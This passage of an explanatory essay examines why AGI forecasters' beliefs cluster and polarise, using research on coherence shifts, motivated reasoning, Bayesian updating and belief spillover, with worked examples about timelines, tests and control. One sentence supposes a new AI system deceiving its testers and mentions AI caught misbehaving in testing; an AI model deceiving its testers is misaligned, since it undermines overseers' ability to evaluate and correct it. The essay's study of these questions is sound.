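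A much simpler calculation illustrates this. Suppose Lena rates six considerations by how strongly they suggest that AGI is near, and gives them 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The average is 0.5, so she leans slightly towards thinking that it is. Now suppose that each rating shifts from its starting value by 0.8 times her current average. The ratings first go up by 0.4, which raises the average to 0.9 and pushes them up again. They settle at 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with an average of 2.5. Lena began with three considerations in favour and two against, and now has five in favour and none against. If her starting average had been −0.5, the same process would have taken it to −2.5. Two people who differ only slightly at the start can therefore end up on opposite sides, each finding that nearly all the evidence supports them, although neither wanted a particular answer to be true.

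It can be reasonable to let a conclusion affect how one reads the evidence. If a detective has strong evidence against a suspect, a blurry photograph probably does show the suspect. Similarly, someone with good reasons to expect fast AI progress can reasonably think that an ambiguous test result reflects a real ability. But it is a mistake to then use the photograph or the test result, with the extra weight the conclusion gave it, as further support for that conclusion. This counts the same evidence twice, as Lena does.

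### How far coherence spreads

In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon varied one fact about Smith to see whether judgments on other points would change. Half of the 64 students read that he had a record of constructive criticism of companies, and the other half read that he had a record of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28 percent decided for Quest, compared with 78 percent in the second. Ratings on the points other than motive started at about the same level in both groups but ended at −0.71 in the first and 0.93 in the second.

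The two groups differed clearly about whether the message was well founded and whether it caused the collapse. Some of this again makes sense, because a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted an unfounded message. The differences on online speech and the newspaper comparison, which have nothing to do with Smith's character, were not statistically significant.

The students then judged a second lawsuit, over bonuses, between a different company and its employees. One side compared the company to a newspaper and the other compared it to a telephone company. Students who had read about the bad Smith were more inclined to accept the "newspaper" side's claims about who deserved credit for the profits (an average of 0.20, against −0.48 for the other group), but the two groups' verdicts didn't differ significantly. So coherence shifts can spread to a separate case, but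 they seem to weaken as the connection becomes more remote. If AGI beliefs behave similarly, these shifts should strengthen the links among beliefs about timelines, takeoff and control more than they link any of those beliefs to views on China policy or AI rights.

People can shift their general beliefs, as well as their judgments about a particular case, to fit the side they favour. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003), 334 volunteers judged a murder case online, and 36 percent found the defendant guilty. Their ratings of the evidence shifted towards their verdicts. So, less strongly, did their beliefs about people in general, such as whether witnesses correctly identify someone they have seen once or twice before. People who decide that AGI is near might similarly become more confident that trends usually continue, and then give this as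 one of their reasons. The effect on general beliefs isn't dependable, since it didn't appear in a companion study in which 183 people judged whether a young couple would get married. The researchers told some of these participants that the task measured their social intelligence, hoping to make them think harder, but this didn't change how far their judgments shifted.

People can fail to notice that their judgments have shifted because they misremember their earlier ones. Holyoak and Simon asked 19 students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before they knew about the case. Students who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Those who had decided for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. The sample was tiny, and the difference between the groups fell just short of significance. But if forecasters' memories work the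 same way, asking them what they thought before they took a side may not be very informative.

Wanting a conclusion and fitting the evidence together can also reinforce each other. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, by the same three researchers as the murder study, reports that simply assigning people to a verdict strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015) found that changing the facts of a case shifted participants' feelings about the people in it to match, and that changing which outcome participants hoped for shifted their judgments of the facts. A wish about one question could thus affect a whole set of beliefs. Suppose someone takes a job that would be hard to justify if AI were about to become dangerous. They might first become a little more optimistic about control, and then find arguments for a slow takeoff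 more convincing.

### The motives each camp sees in the other

Members of both camps have told stories like this about their opponents. In a forum discussion of Epoch, one commenter who had listened to a three-hour interview with two of its researchers thought they made excellent points about bottlenecks, but didn't think these points came close to supporting a timeline of 25 years or more. The commenter concluded that the researchers were convincing themselves that timelines are long so that they could do the exciting work of building systems that can do valuable jobs. Long timelines would also let them believe that AI will spread slowly and that job losses won't cause an economic collapse.

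The matching charge against short timelines is that fear keeps people believing in them. Another forum user described the AI safety community as a network in which anxiety amplifies itself. Someone who thinks AGI might arrive in two years and kill everyone will struggle to stay calm, and others will find them hard to argue with. The user thought debates about timelines had become rather like politics, with people using arguments as weapons, but didn't claim to know which side was right.

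It is easy to think of other motives, and most of them could favour either side.

| Motive | How it could favour short timelines | How it could favour long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Work on AI safety looks more urgent | Skills that took years to learn keep their value |
| Funding | Donors may give more when there is a deadline | Slow research programmes look worth paying for |
| Company value | Investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI | A company selling today's tools looks less likely to be overtaken |
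| Fear | Frightened people notice signs of danger | A distant date is comforting |
| Exciting work | Being involved in the last few years before AGI feels important | People can build powerful systems without feeling reckless |
| Wanting time to prepare | A near date persuades others to start now | People hope that there will be enough time |

A motive can explain either answer, so its existence is hardly any evidence about what caused a person's belief. Suppose 90 percent of a company's staff own its shares, and the percentage is the same among those who reason carefully about AGI and those who don't. Knowing that an employee owns shares then doesn't help to tell which kind of reasoner they are. To find out whether share ownership affects forecasts, researchers would have to compare people who own shares with otherwise similar people who don't.

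That comparison is difficult because people with different motives usually differ in other ways too. Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the public does and have an obvious financial interest in its success, but they also use it more and see more of how it is made. Beliefs can also create motives. Someone who honestly concludes that AGI is decades away and that alignment will probably go well has a good reason to start a company that automates work. An outsider who met this person a year later would see a founder whose beliefs suited the business.

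In the Epoch case, the accusation of motivated reasoning also depended on a judgment about the arguments. The commenter thought they were too weak to support such long timelines, and used the motive to explain why intelligent people believed them anyway. Another participant said that Epoch's culture reacted to short timelines with something like disgust. A member of Epoch's team replied that they had personally moved towards shorter timelines a few years earlier, and asked for examples. The critic gave one, a conversation some years before that began with an offhand remark.

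### Do forecasters expect to live to see AGI?

People who hope to see AGI, perhaps because it might cure ageing, may be tempted to forecast that it will arrive just before they would otherwise die. This idea is called the Maes–Garreau law, and researchers have tested it. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AGI would arrive ten years before that, 30-year-olds would say it was 40 years away and 60-year-olds would say ten.

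Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions and found no sign of this pattern. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simple check on a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which found a correlation of −0.017 between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was. The correlation is in the direction the law predicts, but age accounts for only about 0.03 percent of the variation in the forecasts. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, though some other effect could be hiding it.

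Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding would have been some evidence that something other than knowledge produced both groups' predictions.

They also found that the most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. This clustering doesn't tell us much about motives. People might choose that range because it is close enough to attract attention and far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong, but they might also choose it as an honest guess when they have little idea.

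The lifetime test is reassuring about only one motive. It would miss a motive that affects people of all ages equally, such as wanting one's research to seem important. It could also miss wishful thinking if hopeful forecasters shifted AGI into their own lifetimes and fearful ones shifted it beyond theirs, because the two effects could cancel out and leave almost no overall correlation with age. The predictions may also not be typical of what people believed. *AI timeline predictions* explains that the database includes every prediction its compilers could find, and people who publish a date may differ from those who don't.

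The test would be of little use on today's camps anyway, because most working researchers can expect to live past both Kokotajlo's date and Erdil's. Wanting to see AGI therefore gives them little reason to prefer one date to the other.

Few other studies have tested motives directly on people who forecast AGI, and the evidence for coherence shifts comes from other topics. Besides the invented lawsuits and romances, Simon, Stenstrom and Read list studies of choices between job offers, judgments of probability and financial auditing. AGI forecasters are probably prone to these shifts too, because their evidence is also complicated and ambiguous, and because the shifts appeared in people with nothing at stake. It is much harder to guess how large the shifts would be. Having years to think and publishing numbers that others can check may protect forecasters. But they also have jobs, friends and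 reputations that depend on their views, while the students had none of these at risk.

### Different starting points look like bias

Even a researcher who watched two forecasters evaluate the same evidence would find it hard to tell whether either was biased. Suppose Ravi thinks there is an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2035, and Elsa thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They read a study that concludes AGI will arrive by then. Before seeing the result, both thought there was a 50 percent chance that the study was sound. A sound study would be right 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one 50 percent of the time.

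After reading the study, Ravi should be about 60 percent confident that it is sound, and Elsa about 34 percent. The result fits what Ravi already believed and conflicts with what Elsa believed, so it raises his confidence in the study and lowers hers. An observer who saw Ravi praising the study and Elsa looking for flaws in it might accuse both of defending their side. Yet both have applied the same rule correctly, and their judgments would differ this way even if neither cared when AGI arrives. Both should also move towards the study's conclusion, Ravi to about 90 percent and Elsa to about 37 percent.

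Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. According to Kunda, the most damaging criticism of early research on motivated reasoning was that prior beliefs could explain all of its findings. People might have drawn flattering conclusions about themselves because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Bias also doesn't require a motive. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) note that various researchers have attributed it to failures of memory, such as skewed search, random noise or limited capacity.

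The experiments in which researchers assigned people a verdict, or changed which outcome people hoped for, are more informative because the researchers controlled the cause. If people are assigned at random, the groups will have similar prior beliefs on average, so those beliefs can't explain a later difference between the groups. Comparisons between camps of AGI forecasters lack this advantage because forecasters choose their own employers and camps, although other study designs can partly address this problem.

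Prior beliefs can also be motivated. Elsa may have arrived at 20 percent years ago because she disliked the idea of AGI arriving soon, and have treated every study fairly since. Her response to the new study would look the same if she had arrived at 20 percent through careful research.

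## Is it reasonable to resist changing one belief at a time?

When a prediction about AI fails, the person who made it often keeps the belief behind it and blames something else. Sometimes this is loyalty to a camp, but it can also be reasonable. A belief about AGI rarely implies a prediction without the help of other beliefs, so a failed prediction rarely shows which belief was wrong.

Suppose someone predicts that a new system will pass a hard test of general ability. The prediction rests on the assumptions that current methods are good enough, that the company used enough computing power, that the test measures what its designers intended, and that the testers set the system up properly. If the system fails, at least one of these assumptions is probably false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

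Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and Gershman (2018) traces its history in *How to never be wrong*. The physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. If a prediction fails, they learn that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to everything people believe.

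Astronomers defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing unseen planets, which worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus wasn't moving as the theory predicted. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and calculated in 1845 that an unseen planet could be pulling Uranus off course, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it didn't. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of general relativity explained the orbit without an extra planet.

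The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally protect the "hard core" of central claims in a research programme by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. AGI camps have something similar. For people with short timelines, the core might be that current methods are enough to build AGI, and the belt might include assumptions about which tests are informative. For people with long timelines, the core might be that real-world processes stay slow, and the belt might include the assumption that impressive laboratory results won't carry over to ordinary work.

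When a prediction fails, it is reasonable to doubt only the assumptions that helped produce it. A failed test might be a reason to rethink the test or the methods, but not one's views on AI rights.

### One failed test, two camps

When evidence conflicts with a set of beliefs, we can use probability theory to work out how much to revise each one. Let H be the claim that current methods suffice for AGI, and A the claim that a certain test measures general ability. Tara is 90 percent confident in H, and Owen is 10 percent confident. Both are 60 percent confident in A, and both consider H and A independent.

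They also agree about what to expect from the test. If H and A are both true, the AI has a 5 percent chance of failing. If the test measures general ability but current methods don't suffice, it has a 90 percent chance of failing. If the test doesn't measure general ability, the chance is 50 percent whether or not current methods suffice. The AI then fails.

| Situation | Chance of failure | Tara's probability before | Tara: this and failure | Owen's probability before | Owen: this and failure |
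|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods suffice, test is good | 5% | 54% | 2.7% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Methods suffice, test is bad | 50% | 36% | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| Methods don't suffice, test is good | 90% | 6% | 5.4% | 54% | 48.6% |
| Methods don't suffice, test is bad | 50% | 4% | 2% | 36% | 18% |
| Total | | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 68.9% |

We find Tara's new confidence in H by adding the two rows where methods suffice and dividing by her total, which gives (2.7 + 18) / 28.1, or about 74 percent. Her confidence in the test falls to (2.7 + 5.4) / 28.1, or about 29 percent. The same steps give Owen about 3 percent for H and 71 percent for the test.

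Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed before, yet they used to agree about the test and now they don't. If everyone in their two camps reasoned as they did, an observer could predict people's opinions of the test from their opinions of current methods, which would have been impossible the day before. Opinions of the test have become part of the package, although nobody copied anyone or wanted a particular answer.

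Most of Tara's remaining confidence in H comes from the possibility that the test is bad. If she learned that it was good, her confidence should drop to about 33 percent. She therefore has an honest reason to argue about the test's design, though to Owen this may look like making excuses.

### How far a core belief can be protected

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for a simpler case, in which a result proves that H and A can't both be true and has no other effect:

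P(H | result) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(A | H) × P(H))

If two people are each 60 percent confident in the test, the one who starts at 90 percent on H falls to 78 percent, while the one who starts at 50 percent falls to 29 percent. The first person loses less, but that depends on their confidence in the test. If they had been 90 percent sure that the test was good, their confidence in H would have dropped to 47 percent. Confidence in a belief holds up well only when it starts out much higher than confidence in the assumptions around it.

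Gershman argues that much of what psychologists regard as stubbornness may be this kind of reasoning. It also requires people to have other explanations that would make the surprising result likely, and experiments suggest that they readily find them. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, when they could have attributed the failures to chance. An adult with the same habit might look for a specific reason why an AI system failed a test when the failure was partly bad luck.

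As with Elsa's low starting figure in the previous section, the formula can't show whether the 90 percent came from careful work or wishful thinking. The philosopher Mandelbaum doubts that the arithmetic describes people at all. On this view, belief change works more like an immune system, protecting people's sense that they are good and competent. People fairly easily give up beliefs they don't care about, but evidence against beliefs they do care about can strengthen those beliefs.

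But a person who follows the arithmetic can't resist forever if later systems built with current methods keep failing the same test, and each result is independent of the others once we know whether H and A are true.

| Failures in a row | Tara on H | Tara on the test | Owen on H | Owen on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 74% | 29% | 3% | 71% |
| 2 | 61% | 33% | 2% | 81% |
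| 3 | 48% | 47% | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 23% | 74% | 0.4% | 96% |

After the first failure, Tara mostly blames the test. But AI should pass a bad test about half the time, so every further failure makes that explanation less likely. After five failures she thinks the test is probably good and H is probably false, and she and Owen are close to agreeing again. It was reasonable to blame the test at first, but someone who still blames the test as firmly after the fifth failure isn't reasoning as Tara did.

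### When the same evidence drives people apart

Tara and Owen moved in opposite directions on the test, but both became less confident in H. People who see the same evidence sometimes move apart on the main question. In the best-known experiment, by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. The supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and the opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Two psychologists later described this divergence as "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

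*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives examples of people who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without making a mistake in reasoning. In one, Alice and Bob look at an unfinished chess game between two colleagues, Smith and Jones, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is.

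Jern and colleagues show that evidence can't move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if they agree about how the evidence arises and disagree only about something that affects it through the hypothesis itself. For example, if a patient's disease alone determines a test result, two doctors must treat the result as pointing to the same disease, however different their initial diagnoses. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if they also disagree about a second factor that affects the result directly, such as the patient's blood sugar.

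Many background beliefs affect how people interpret evidence about AGI. Suppose a company announces that AGI is two years away. Someone who thinks companies mostly report what they see in their labs will take this as a sign that AGI is near, but someone who thinks companies make bold announcements when progress slows and they need money could take it as a sign that AGI is further off. People can also draw opposite conclusions from safety incidents. Jern and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plous in which people read about a nuclear plant breakdown that staff had safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became surer that it was safe, perhaps because they saw the containment as a success, while opponents became surer that it was dangerous. News that an AI system was caught misbehaving during testing could easily have the same effect.

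They also explain the death penalty study in a way that applies well to AGI dates. Suppose AGI must arrive in one of four periods: before 2030, in the 2030s, in the 2040s, or later. Alice gives these periods probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, and Bob gives them 10, 10, 20 and 60. They read two studies, one favouring the earliest period and one favouring the latest. Each study has a 70 percent chance of favouring the true period and a 10 percent chance of favouring any particular wrong one. Alice's confidence that AGI will arrive before 2040 should rise from 80 to 85 percent, and Bob's should fall from 20 to 15.

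This happens because the two studies together count against the middle periods. Alice had most of her early probability on the earliest period, so she loses little of it, and the same is true of Bob and the latest period. Both now also think the opposite extreme is slightly more likely, up from 10 percent to about 13.

Moving apart in this way has a limit. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that if two people agree about how likely a piece of evidence would be for each AGI date, it can't shift one person's whole forecast earlier and the other's whole forecast later. The first shift would require evidence that fits the earliest date better than the latest, and the second would require the opposite. So if a new result moves one camp's whole forecast earlier and the other's later, the camps must also disagree about how likely that result would be for each date.

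Jern and colleagues claim only that the earlier experiments can't rule out that people reasoned in these ways, not that they did. To check that their examples weren't unusual, they also filled in the probabilities at random. In the kinds of situation where beliefs can move apart at all, moving apart was the correct response in roughly 5 to 12 percent of trials.

People seem to follow this kind of reasoning, but weakly. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 American adults. Participants judged which of two types of made-up disease a patient had. Each type had two variants, and participants learned how common each variant was before seeing two conflicting test results. In one condition, an ideal reasoner who started at 65 percent confidence in the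 more common type should have risen to 83 percent, so two groups told that different types were common should have disagreed more after seeing the results.

In that condition, 45 percent of participants became surer of their first opinion, compared with 31 percent of a control group for whom the results should have made no difference. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups, so people moved apart much less than they should have. A computer model limited to two possibilities at a time fitted their answers best. People judging a disease they have no stake in may therefore polarise too slowly. If AGI camps move apart quickly, their members may have a great deal of background knowledge, or something besides this kind of reasoning may be pushing them apart.

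### Opinions that people can see coming

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) says that explanations like this leave out the most troubling cases, in which people can predict how their own opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. He had no view on whether there is a real distinction between statements made true by the meanings of their words and statements made true by how the world is. But most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict what he would come to believe in each place. A student choosing today between an AI company and a sceptical university department might make a similar prediction about their own views on AGI.

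On the standard view, a reasonable person's confidence now should equal the average of the levels it might reach later, weighted by how likely each is, so they can't expect it to move in a particular direction. Tara met this condition. Before the test, she thought AI had a 28.1 percent chance of failing, which would lower her confidence in H to 74 percent, and a 71.9 percent chance of passing, which would raise it to 96 percent. The weighted average is 90 percent, which was her confidence before the test. Jern's chess spectators could meet the condition too, because they didn't know which player the board would favour. Cohen couldn't meet it if he expected five years at Oxford to make him more confident in the distinction.

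Dorst argues that predictable changes in belief can still be reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person can't be sure how confident it should make them. The main example is a puzzle in which someone has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. A coin toss decides in advance whether it can. Someone who sees a word knows that the string can be completed, but someone who doesn't see one may be missing something obvious.

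In Dorst's simple model, a player named Haley finds a word half the time when there is one:

| What happens | How often | Standard view | Dorst's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and Haley finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and Haley misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average confidence that there is a word | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst thinks that when Haley misses a word, the letters often contain subtle hints of one, and that she should respond to those hints even though she can't be certain they are there. Her confidence is then always at least as accurate as on the standard view, and sometimes more so. But it rises on average. Over a long series of puzzles, she can expect to become confident that more than half of them have words, although she knows that coin tosses decided which ones do.

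Looking for flaws in an argument is a similar kind of search. If Owen reads a study that finds rapid AI progress, he already knows many things that could be wrong with such studies, so he may find a real flaw. If he doesn't find one, he still can't be sure there isn't one. After many such studies, he may have drifted further towards long timelines, even though each search was a sensible attempt to find the truth. Dorst points out that people polarise predictably mostly when evidence is mixed, complicated or hard to interpret, and the evidence on AGI is all three.

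The main criticism is that evidence may not be ambiguous in Dorst's sense, where people can reasonably be unsure what it is reasonable to believe. Dorst proves that, if updates must be expected to improve accuracy, predictable changes of opinion can be reasonable if and only if evidence can be ambiguous in this way. The philosopher Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired Dorst, argues in the opposite direction that if reasonable people can't plan to drift towards a conclusion, as may seem obvious, then evidence can't be ambiguous.

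*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives another reason for doubt. It considers a pilot who works out from the fuel gauges that the plane can reach Los Angeles, then learns that a lack of oxygen has made such reasoning no better than chance. Many philosophers think the pilot should go back to being 50 percent confident. A natural way to justify this is to treat the pilot's reasoning as an instrument, like a broken thermometer. The paper argues that this justification fails if the pilot is supposed to be unsure what the evidence supports, and it suggests modelling such cases without that uncertainty. If Haley's doubts are of the same kind, Dorst loses one of the most intuitive reasons for rejecting the standard view.

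Even if Dorst is right about ambiguity, his result gives a forecaster only a limited excuse. By his standard, an update is reasonable if it is expected to be better than not updating. In a footnote, Dorst considers also requiring that no better update be available, in which case he assumes that Haley has none. But forecasters usually do have a better update available. Owen could spend just as long looking for flaws in studies that find slow progress, and he would expect that to make him more accurate too.

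### When resistance becomes a fault

If resisting evidence can be reasonable, an observer can't conclude that someone is biased just because they blamed the test instead of changing their belief. The observer has to look at how the person resisted the evidence.

One warning sign is an excuse that nobody thought of until the prediction had failed. On Gershman's account, the strength of an excuse depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the result, not on when someone thought of it. But people who already know the result can easily exaggerate how plausible an excuse was. Suppose Tara would have said before the test that its answer key had a 2 percent chance of being badly wrong. Since she thought the AI had a 28.1 percent chance of failing, she can now be at most about 7 percent confident in this explanation (2 / 28.1), even if a bad answer key would have guaranteed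 failure. If she says a bad answer key is probably what happened, she is far more confident than her earlier estimates justify.

Neptune was also an excuse made afterwards, but it was a good one because astronomers could check it by pointing a telescope at a particular spot, and they could have found nothing there. Lakatos thought a research programme makes progress only if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. If Tara says the AI failed because it couldn't store notes between steps, she should expect it to do much better once it can. If the AI passes and Owen says it had seen the answers during training, he should expect it to fail on new questions of the same kind. But "tests never capture what AI can really do" would explain any failure, so it doesn't help anyone predict the next result.

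Another sign is confidence in a core belief that rises with good news but never falls with bad news. Tara would have gone up to 96 percent if the AI had passed, so she has to go down when it fails. If she stays at 90 percent, she must hold that a pass wouldn't have raised her confidence either, and she should have said so before the test. She can blame the test for most of the failure and lower her confidence in H only a little, but she does have to lower it.

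The hardest sign to judge is a habit of accepting only the tests that favour one's side, because fair reasoners also trust a test more when they expected its result, as Ravi did with the study he and Elsa read. People are at fault when they count welcome results but give unwelcome ones no weight.

Small differences in how people treat evidence can add up quickly. Suppose AI takes ten unrelated tests, each with a 60 percent chance of measuring general ability, and passes five. Someone who starts at 50 percent on H and uses Tara and Owen's assumptions for every test should end at about 40 percent. Someone who counts the passes the same way but dismisses the failures will end above 99 percent, and someone who counts only the failures will end below 1 percent. The last two could each defend every dismissal with a plausible complaint about the test, so an observer would have to compare how they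 treated all ten.

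## What happens to related beliefs when one belief is changed by experiment?

An experimenter can change one belief and see whether related beliefs change too. Watching how people react to news rarely shows how their beliefs are connected, because they choose what to read and start from different views. If changing one belief changes the others, the beliefs have what Converse called dynamic constraint, whereas a correlation between beliefs shows only static constraint. He defined dynamic constraint as the probability that a change in one belief would, from the believer's point of view, require a compensating change in another.

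The clearest cases are logical. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, tax less and borrow less. But people notice the conflict only if they think about all three together, and Converse noted that Americans who wanted more welfare services tended to be keener than others on cutting taxes. He also described an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered logically connected statements through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning the connections. A week later, the students' answers to the same statements were more consistent. Converse inferred that just thinking about a subject makes people's beliefs about it more consistent, so he expected more consistency among politicians than voters. By the same reasoning, we should expect a lot of consistency among people who think about AGI for a living.

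### Why a correlation isn't enough

A correlation between short timelines and worry about control doesn't show that changing someone's timeline would change how worried they are. The psychologist Mark Brandt, interviewed in Grossmann's *How we connect our political beliefs* (2022), compared correlations from one-off surveys with data collected from the same people over years. The one-off correlations closely matched those between people's long-run averages. Brandt concludes that one-off correlations mostly reflect a society's dividing lines and are a poor guide to what else a person would reconsider after changing their mind about one issue.

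Comparing people's beliefs before and after a major event doesn't show whether one belief changed another, because the event may affect several beliefs directly. If a new AI system were far more capable than anyone expected and also deceived its testers, many people might shorten their timelines and worry more about control, even if neither change caused the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people information that bears directly on only one belief. If those people also differ from everyone else on a second belief, the difference must have come through the first belief or through something the two beliefs share.

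One kind of constraint can also exist without the other. If an article made everyone ten percentage points more confident in each of two beliefs, the beliefs would have moved together perfectly, but the correlation between them across people would stay the same, even if it had been zero.

### Four opinion articles

Coppock and Green report a large test of this kind in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022). They ran the same experiment on two samples of the American public, recruited through the online services Mechanical Turk and Lucid, and on a sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Each participant read one of four newspaper opinion articles or none. One article opposed tax subsidies for transport infrastructure, another supported a flat tax, a third criticised government health care for veterans, and the fourth defended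 Wall Street against regulation. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic.

All four articles made libertarian complaints about government waste or interference in markets, so a reader persuaded by one might lose some confidence in government generally and change their views on the other topics too. The table gives the average changes in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). It also gives the spillover, which is the change on the other topics as a percentage of the change on the article's own topic, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

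| Sample | People | Average correlation between answers on different topics | Movement on the article's topic | Movement on other topics | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (Mechanical Turk) | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8% to 9%) |
| Public (Lucid) | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |
| Political professionals | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−26% to 26%) |

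Coppock and Green estimated 48 effects on the articles' own topics, and 39 were statistically significant. They also estimated 144 effects on other topics. Nine of those were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the researchers questioned participants again after 10 and 30 days, the direct effects had faded somewhat but persisted, and views on the other topics still hadn't changed.

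The published article reports a spillover across all three samples of 1.4 percent of the direct effect. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)*, posted on Coppock's website, corrects this to −1.7 percent. The interval is still −8 to 6 percent, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

These results give only limited evidence on whether changing one belief in a package changes the others. In the two public samples, answers on different topics were almost uncorrelated, so there was hardly a package to test. The professionals' answers had a correlation of 0.22, but the experiment measured their spillover imprecisely. Even if that correlation came entirely from one belief causing another, an article should have moved views on other topics by only about 22 percent as much as views on its own topic. The experiment found no sign of spillover among the professionals, who were the group most like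 AGI specialists, but the interval for them goes up to 26 percent, so it couldn't rule out a spillover of 22 percent.

### More closely related questions

Coppock and Green also tried questions with more obvious connections. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For some, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", which raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Four later questions, about marriage licences, same-sex marriage and school prayer, also raised religious issues, and answers to all five questions correlated with one another at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Yet answers to the four later questions did not change reliably. In a repeat with nearly 3,000 people, the only significant change among them was the opposite of what was expected, with people slightly less willing to excuse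 officials who object to same-sex marriage from issuing licences.

A weakness of this experiment is that the extra words changed the question as well as people's answers. Someone could have thought all along that only religious employers deserve an exemption, in which case there was no change of belief that could spread to related beliefs.

Their third test doesn't have this problem. It repeats an experiment by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, in which everyone saw a graph of income inequality in the United States. In one version, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100 and the rise looked small. The other version zoomed in, so the rise looked dramatic, and the share of people who believed inequality had risen was about 66 percent, up from 39 percent with the first version. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by only 0.18 standard deviations in the original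 study and 0.07 in the repeat, although people who think inequality has grown might be expected to think the system is less fair. Neither drop was statistically significant. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise study, gives a drop of about 0.10, just short of significance, so there may have been a small spillover.

Other researchers have occasionally found spillover between closely related subjects. Coppock and Green cite a study by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations with voters about transgender rights also changed the voters' opinions on gay rights. Coppock and Green also concede that the people easiest to persuade about one topic could be those whose beliefs are least connected. If people with tightly connected beliefs ignored the articles, the experiments would have missed the spillover that persuading them would have caused.

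### Pointing out a contradiction

If professionals don't apply what they learn about one issue to others, it is puzzling that their views fit together better than the public's. Coppock and Green suggest that other people correct them. To test this, they asked people whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted to change federal spending on education. In the original sample 30 percent contradicted themselves, for example by wanting a smaller government and more spending on education. In the repeat, 24 percent did. (The published article attributes part of this experiment to Mechanical Turk, but the errata explain that both samples came from Lucid.)

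The researchers pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people and asked them about education again. They then asked everyone about five other areas, including defence, foreign aid and health care for poor families. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), supporters of smaller government averaged 0.32 if they had not been told about the contradiction and 0.14 if they had. In the repeat study, the averages were 0.23 and 0.08. Too few supporters of larger government had contradicted themselves to give a clear result.

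A remark about one kind of spending changed answers about others, although it contained no new facts about any of them. Politicians hear such remarks all the time from party leaders, interest groups and commentators. A forecaster who writes online that AGI is two years away and that safety research can wait presumably hears them too. Replies pointing out the tension might lead the forecaster to think harder, or just to say whatever attracts fewer complaints. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

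### Spillover between neighbouring beliefs

Two other experiments did find spillover. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, surveyed 3,004 Americans in one study and 2,999 in another. They used the first round of answers to draw a network of attitudes, linked by how strongly they were related. Before the second round, they registered predictions about which other attitudes would change, and by how much, if they changed one attitude. They then randomly assigned people to a control group, a message about banking, or a message about terrorism or crime, depending on the study.

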